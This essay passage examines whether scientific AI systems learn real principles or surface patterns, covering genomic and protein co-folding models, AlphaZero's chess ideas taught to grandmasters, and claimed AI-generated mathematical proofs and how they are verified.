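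The network had therefore learned which variants matter near particular genes, but not a rule that carries over to other genes. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* reached the same conclusion with a wide range of training settings. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* found the same limit in Evo2, a language model trained on DNA. Training on personal genomes did, however, improve predictions of DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, in regions the network had not seen. The influences on methylation may be more local and so easier to learn.

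People inherit neighbouring letters together, which makes it hard for a network to learn which letter affects a gene. Suppose one letter raises a gene's activity and another nearby does nothing, but almost everyone who has the first also has the second. A network can use either to predict activity. If it uses the second, its predictions will hold for new people from the same population but fail where the two letters occur separately. When Rastogi and colleagues trained a network on Europeans and tested it on Yoruba people from Nigeria, the correlation was only 0.17. They attribute most of this drop to the network's failure to identify the letters that cause the difference. Experiments that change one letter at a time would help, but more genomes of the same kind might not.

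### Fitting small molecules into proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by binding to a pocket on a protein's surface, so chemists want to know exactly how a candidate molecule will fit there. The forces between atoms are well understood, but calculating how thousands of atoms in water will arrange themselves takes too long, so physics-based methods have to simplify the calculation.

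Co-folding models learn from measured structures how proteins and small molecules are arranged together. They take a protein's amino acid sequence and a small molecule's chemical formula, and predict the position of every atom in both. Most also look up related proteins from other species and similar known structures. The best known is AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024.

Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the molecule's atoms are, by a kind of average, within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a standard test on which AlphaFold 3 was correct for about 81% of molecules, compared with 38% for the best earlier network. Given the pocket's location, AlphaFold 3 was correct for over 93%.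 A widely used physics-based program reached about 60% on the same task.

### Pockets that should no longer work

Masters and colleagues asked whether these models place a molecule where the forces would hold it. They started with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and a human protein called CDK2 that binds it. ATP has a negatively charged tail, which positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold in place. The researchers changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, in three different ways, and gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics-based simulations to check whether ATP should still bind:

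| The 11 amino acids become | Time ATP stays bound in simulation | Where the models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| (unchanged) | 61% | in the pocket, as measured |
| glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | in the pocket, nearly as before |
| phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | entirely in the pocket for two models, still drawn to it for the others |
| amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | in the pocket, mostly in a similar position |

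Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The first alteration is weak evidence against the models, because in the simulation ATP often stayed in the emptied pocket. The other two are much stronger evidence, because no ATP stayed in the pocket.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not, the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the four models placed the inhibitor correctly in the original pocket and barely moved it in any of the altered ones. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, misplaced it even in the original pocket. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes with original and altered pockets. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for the original pockets. With altered pockets, 42% to 52% still had the molecule in its old position.

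The models' predictions were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When the researchers gradually replaced the parts of a glucose molecule that form hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule further out of its pocket at each step. Chai-1 placed it outside the pocket after the first replacement. Masters and colleagues count this in Chai-1's favour, but in their simulation the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time after that replacement. When they replaced ATP's negative tail with positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually shifted part of the molecule, while the other two models' predictions hardly changed.

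Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because changing 11 amino acids out of about 300 hardly affects which related proteins and known structures the model looks up, so most of its input stays the same. The training data probably contribute too. They consist of complexes that formed, so they include many molecules in pockets and almost none that failed to bind.

### Proteins with almost half their sequence changed

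Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 responds to changes in the protein as a whole. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins, mainly near the middle of the chain. They chose replacements that should disrupt the structure, such as a large water-loving amino acid in place of a small oily one.

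AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins when 40% of their amino acids had been replaced. Its confidence fell slowly and was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction when 20% had been replaced. Its predictions of where separate chains meet were more sensitive, and about half of them had changed at 20%.

Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original protein, so they do not know what shape the altered proteins would take. Natural relatives often share a fold even when more than half of their amino acids differ, so an unchanged prediction is more plausible than it sounds. But evolution removes changes that ruin a protein, and the researchers had chosen their changes to ruin it. They also tested 15 proteins that experiments had shown to switch between folds, changing the parts responsible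 for the switch. The predictions again stayed close to the original fold until about 40% of the protein had changed.

The predictions of another network, ESMFold, changed much more. ESMFold does not look up related proteins, which fits Masters and colleagues' explanation, though the two networks also differ in other ways. Nobody has checked whether ESMFold's altered predictions are right. AlphaFold 3 was just as insensitive for proteins without a close relative in its training data, which is also puzzling. If it reproduces known structures, it must be able to match proteins to them from quite distant resemblances.

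### Structures the models had not seen

Despite these results, a large test in October 2026 found that co-folding models can be useful for new molecules. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. While looking for drugs against Mac1, part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, they had measured the structures of 551 small molecules bound to it. They had published none of these structures before the models' training data ended. For 489, the measurements were clear enough to judge a prediction.

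AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70% of the molecules correctly, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. The physics-based program DOCK3.7 placed 40%, although it received a measured structure of Mac1 and the co-folding models received only the sequence. AlphaFold 3's confidence also indicated fairly well which of its predictions were right. Its errors were no larger for molecules unlike any Mac1 molecule in the training data, which is hard to explain if it was only copying the nearest known case.

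However, up to 326 structures of Mac1 bound to earlier molecules from the same project were public before training ended. All 551 new molecules sit in the same pocket, and most are variations on a few core shapes, so a model that had learned how molecules usually attach to this pocket could do well on them.

The models did badly where the protein had to change shape. In 20 of the complexes, a loop of Mac1 swings open by about 8 ångströms to make room for the molecule, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. In 19 others, the protein's backbone twists. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists, along with eight that did not happen. Even so, it often placed the molecule correctly. Some of the movements may be due partly to how the proteins pack together in a crystal, which the models had no information about.

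A drug project also has to find out which molecules bind at all. Kim and colleagues tested this on three other proteins, for which earlier teams had made and tested hundreds of candidates. AlphaFold 3's confidence was worse than the docking program's scores at separating molecules that bind from those that don't. This agrees with the result from the altered pockets, because a model that puts a molecule in the usual place whether or not it would stay there can't be much help in deciding whether it binds. Boltz-2, which has a separate part trained to predict the strength of binding, did better than AlphaFold 3.

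Results are also worse for less familiar proteins. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an earlier version of Boltz on 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large group of proteins that many drugs target. The test used only GPCR families that were absent from Boltz's training data. Boltz predicted the core of the protein well, but its top-ranked position for the small molecule was within 2.5 ångströms of the measured position in only 37% of cases. It often placed molecules in the main pocket when they bind elsewhere on the protein. In 84 of the failures, Boltz had found the right area, and physics-based programs corrected 45 of these. The first author and two others work at Schrödinger, which sells such programs.

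### Why both results can hold

Pockets in natural proteins fit the molecules that bind to them, so a model can predict most natural complexes in two ways. It can work out the molecule's position from the forces, or it can recognise the kind of pocket and put the molecule where similar ones go. Both methods give nearly the same answer on natural proteins, just as an ellipse and a law of force predict the same orbit for a planet. They give different answers only if someone fills the pocket with bulky amino acids and leaves the rest of the protein unchanged.

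A typical drug project changes the molecule, not the protein, so recognising the pocket can be very useful. The Mac1 results show that this kind of knowledge can extend to hundreds of molecules that differ from the known ones. It fails when the protein moves in an unfamiliar way, when a drug binds in an unusual place, or when a mutation destroys the pocket. The last case matters in medicine, since tumours and viruses often become resistant to a drug through mutations in the pocket where it binds. These mutations usually change only one or two amino acids, so the tests with 11 changes may be a poor guide to how well a model would predict resistance.

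AlphaGenome has a similar weakness. Genes differ from one another in many ways, so a network can rank them by a combination of typical patterns. But two people's versions of one gene may differ by only a few letters, and then the network has to predict the effect of each letter.

### What only new structures can test

A retrospective test uses structures that are already public. The training data may include their close relatives, and developers may have adjusted their model until it did well on that test. A prospective test uses answers that did not exist or were still secret when the developers trained the model. The strictest prospective tests also require predictions to be final before anyone does the experiment, as in weather forecasting. Kim and colleagues already had their structures when they ran the models, but the models could not have learned from those structures.

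Prospective tests also use cases as they arise, rather than selecting them to expose a model's weaknesses. The 20 open loops turned up as chemists tried to make better drugs, so AlphaFold 3's failure rate on them gives some indication of what a similar project can expect. But such a test cannot explain a success, because new natural complexes seldom show whether the model relied on recognition or physics. Finding out requires altered pockets, ideally ones that researchers also make and measure in the laboratory.

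The GPCR study shows that a test on public structures can mislead when the model was trained on some of them. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues repeated the test with the newer Boltz-2, whose training data included 73 of the 253 complexes. Boltz-2 placed the molecules more accurately overall, but most of the improvement was on those 73. On the other 180, the difference between the two versions was small enough to be due to chance.

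## Machine discoveries and whether people can follow them

Experts can examine a machine's chess move or proof on its own, whereas nobody can pick a single discovery out of a weather network. They can ask how the machine found the move or proof and whether people can learn it. The best-known discoveries of this kind owe much to reinforcement learning or to search, which means systematically trying out possibilities, so they are weaker evidence of what machines can learn by copying than they seem.

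### Looking for unknown ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself, has two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue. Chess programs can beat people through more calculation alone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lack but could learn (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

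The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in the activity. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, which should be higher when the idea is present. To find a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for weights that gave the preferred line the higher score at every move, while keeping the sum of the weights' sizes as small as possible, which leaves most weights at zero.

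Suppose the activity consists of only three numbers. They are (3, 1, 5) and (4, 2, 5) over two moves of the line AlphaZero prefers, and (1, 3, 5) and (2, 1, 6) over the corresponding moves of a line it rejects. Only the first number is higher on the preferred line both times, so the weights (1, 0, 0) separate the two lines, and the first number stands for whatever made AlphaZero prefer that line. In the layers that Schut and colleagues studied, the activity had 16,384 numbers.

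The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned near the end of its training, without deciding in advance what those ideas would be. They used positions on which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

Many of the directions were useless or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero could teach each one. They collected positions that fitted the direction and used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. This version chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of those positions. The researchers trained it to copy AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions, then tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

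To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They then tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activity in each set separately. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the directions left after the earlier test. Fewer than 2% of the original directions passed both tests. Even these may not all be new to people, because grandmasters may understand ideas that rarely come up in their games.

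### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they included Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, both of whom have held the world title. Each grandmaster worked on three or four ideas, with about four puzzles for each. They solved the puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

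| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without that advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

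The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The grandmasters may have started to look for stranger moves in general after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who always look for unusual ideas. But the grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks trained on random AlphaZero positions. We therefore can't tell from the grandmasters' scores whether they learned a particular idea or got used to AlphaZero's style.

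The grandmasters also learned without a description of the idea. Schut and colleagues can explain the plan in each puzzle, but they concede that it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for one idea have in common. Krenn and colleagues' test, in which the student has to explain what the machine taught, would be much harder to pass.

### What AlphaZero owes to copying

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts could be read from its network after training. It had rediscovered much of what players already knew. The case shows that a machine can have knowledge people lack, but because AlphaZero did not copy people, it does not show that copying can produce such knowledge. The chess models trained on human games stayed far below AlphaZero's level.

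AlphaZero learned partly by copying its own search, not people. During training, its network learned to predict the moves the search preferred. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone because it looked ahead. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to copy.

Copying an idea can be efficient once the idea exists. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student networks did as well on new positions for that idea as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

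### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A computer can check a mathematical discovery no matter how a machine arrived at it. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, you can write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and note that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). In Lean, a programming language for proofs, you must also define "even" exactly and justify each step by a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A program then checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms as written, unless the program has a bug.

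Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a problem asks whether a gentle push can make a fluid move infinitely fast. If the formal statement leaves out the requirement that the push be gentle, Lean will accept a proof that uses an infinite push. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that a formal proof does not establish that a result is new or important. Such a proof also may not help anyone see why the theorem is true.

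### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations, which weather forecasters use, describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. For example, a speed of 1/(1 − *t*) is 1 at time 0, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and it grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. The energy can stay finite if the fast region shrinks quickly enough. The energy of motion in that region is proportional to its volume times the square of the speed, so if the speed grows tenfold while the volume falls to a thousandth, the energy falls to a tenth.

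On 8 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit under the Navier–Stokes equations. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid at rest that a smooth outside force sets in motion. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations become enormous but almost cancel, so the outside force can remain smooth. The proof settles one of the official versions of the problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, though OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. It does not settle what happens without an outside force, because the fluid in the proof starts at rest and would stay at rest without one.

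OpenAI searched for the proof with many copies of an unreleased model. In the group that found it, about 10,000 of these copies, called agents, worked at the same time. They could act on their own, run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

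People also guided the search. OpenAI's staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, along with some easier problems. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another program to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on.

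Reports differed on how settled the result was. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presented the problem as solved but noted the controversy. In the days after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that anyone can check the published Lean proof with a computer. Experts must still judge whether its formal statement matches the official problem, and understanding the argument takes even longer.

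### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. It also reports a claimed answer to a question about infinite-dimensional algebra that had been open since the 1940s.

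These results needed much less search than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI said most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes exceptions, including a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI had people edit that manuscript for readability.

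OpenAI began making corrections almost at once. On 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science. Lean would have rejected a proof with that error, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading, which often takes months or years for a major result. Even at one week per manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to read all 722.

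An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release. The panel said the collection contained solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results, but not the prompts.

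### Copying, rewards and search in mathematics

In its account of the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI does not say how it trained the model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), an OpenAI researcher attributes an earlier model's gold-medal-level performance on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time for each answer. If OpenAI trained the newer model in a similar way, rewards for successful reasoning probably contributed a good deal to its results.

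Mathematics suits training on outcomes because a computer can check many answers. A model trained only to copy papers learns what mathematicians write, including their mistakes. Training on outcomes lets a model try many approaches and rewards it when one works, even if no mathematician has ever used that approach.

A checker also makes search far more powerful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof only once in a thousand attempts. Anyone who asked it once would conclude that it could not solve the problem. But in 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is above 99.99%, and a checker can pick it out. A majority vote would miss such a rare proof. OpenAI's agents exchanged ideas, so their attempts were not independent, and the calculation only illustrates how search can make a rare success reliable.

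Copying must still have supplied much of the groundwork, since a language model normally learns mathematical language and known methods from human text. The agents could also look things up. Researchers could measure how much reinforcement learning added by giving the same problems, search and checker to a version of the model from before that training. Only OpenAI can do this while the model is unreleased.

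### Finding an answer that somebody already had

A model can also seem to make a discovery when it has found somebody else's. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had instead retrieved existing solutions. This was still useful, because the person who listed the problems as open had evidently missed them.

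The Navier–Stokes case is more complicated. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours connected with their work. The company says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two researchers' use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

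This matters for the science as well as the credit, because if unpublished ideas had reached the training data, some of the apparent discovery would have been copying. Even a rumour that someone has solved a problem can help, since computing time is better used on that problem than on one that may be out of reach. The Lean proof cannot show whether either happened, because it would be equally valid whoever had the idea.

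A similar dispute arose in biology later that month. Reuters reported that Anthropic credited its model, Claude, with a part in discovering a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But according to a Copenhagen group's account in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, some of the knowledge came from what the scientists told the model, rather than from its training or search. Experiments can test whether an enzyme works as claimed, but determining how much Claude discovered requires a record of what it received and what it added.

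### Checking, using and grasping

People can check some results they do not understand. Lean makes this possible for proofs of any length, and chess players can test an unfamiliar move by playing on from it. Mathematicians can also safely build on a checked theorem without following its proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a machine's earlier disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points has already inspired further work by others. This is the company's own account, but other mathematicians can confirm it from the papers that follow.

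A person can also use an idea without being able to state it, as the grandmasters did when they found AlphaZero's moves in new positions. To grasp the idea, the person would also need to know when it applies and what would change if the position were slightly different. By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, a mathematician who grasped the Navier–Stokes proof could recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the full calculation. Picturing a vortex that tightens and stretches is a start towards that. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results, which suggests that the work of understanding them has barely begun.

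A person can understand a result without following the whole search for it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while finding the Navier–Stokes proof, a hundred times as many as in the neuroscience collection that would take a person more than 20 years to read. Most of these tokens presumably came from failed attempts and messages between agents. Human mathematicians also discard their notes and publish only the proof.

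### What selected cases leave out

A list of successes doesn't show how often a machine succeeds. For the October release, OpenAI did disclose that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 published groups of results equal about 9% of that number, but this isn't a success rate, because one group can contain several results, OpenAI chose which to publish, and some of the proofs may be wrong. The computing time is also uncertain. If the model spent three hours on every problem, including those it failed to solve, the total comes to about 32 hours for each published group.

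Tests with a fixed list of problems give a better idea of the success rate. In February 2026, a group of leading mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, and Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (2026) reports that it solved five. But with only ten problems, five successes are compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The test also cannot show how often a model finds something that nobody knows, because people had already solved these problems.

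Schut and colleagues kept only ideas that AlphaZero could teach to a weaker version of itself, so their success with the grandmasters does not show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero knows. Some of the candidates they discarded may have been meaningless, but others may have been real ideas that are hard to learn from a few examples.
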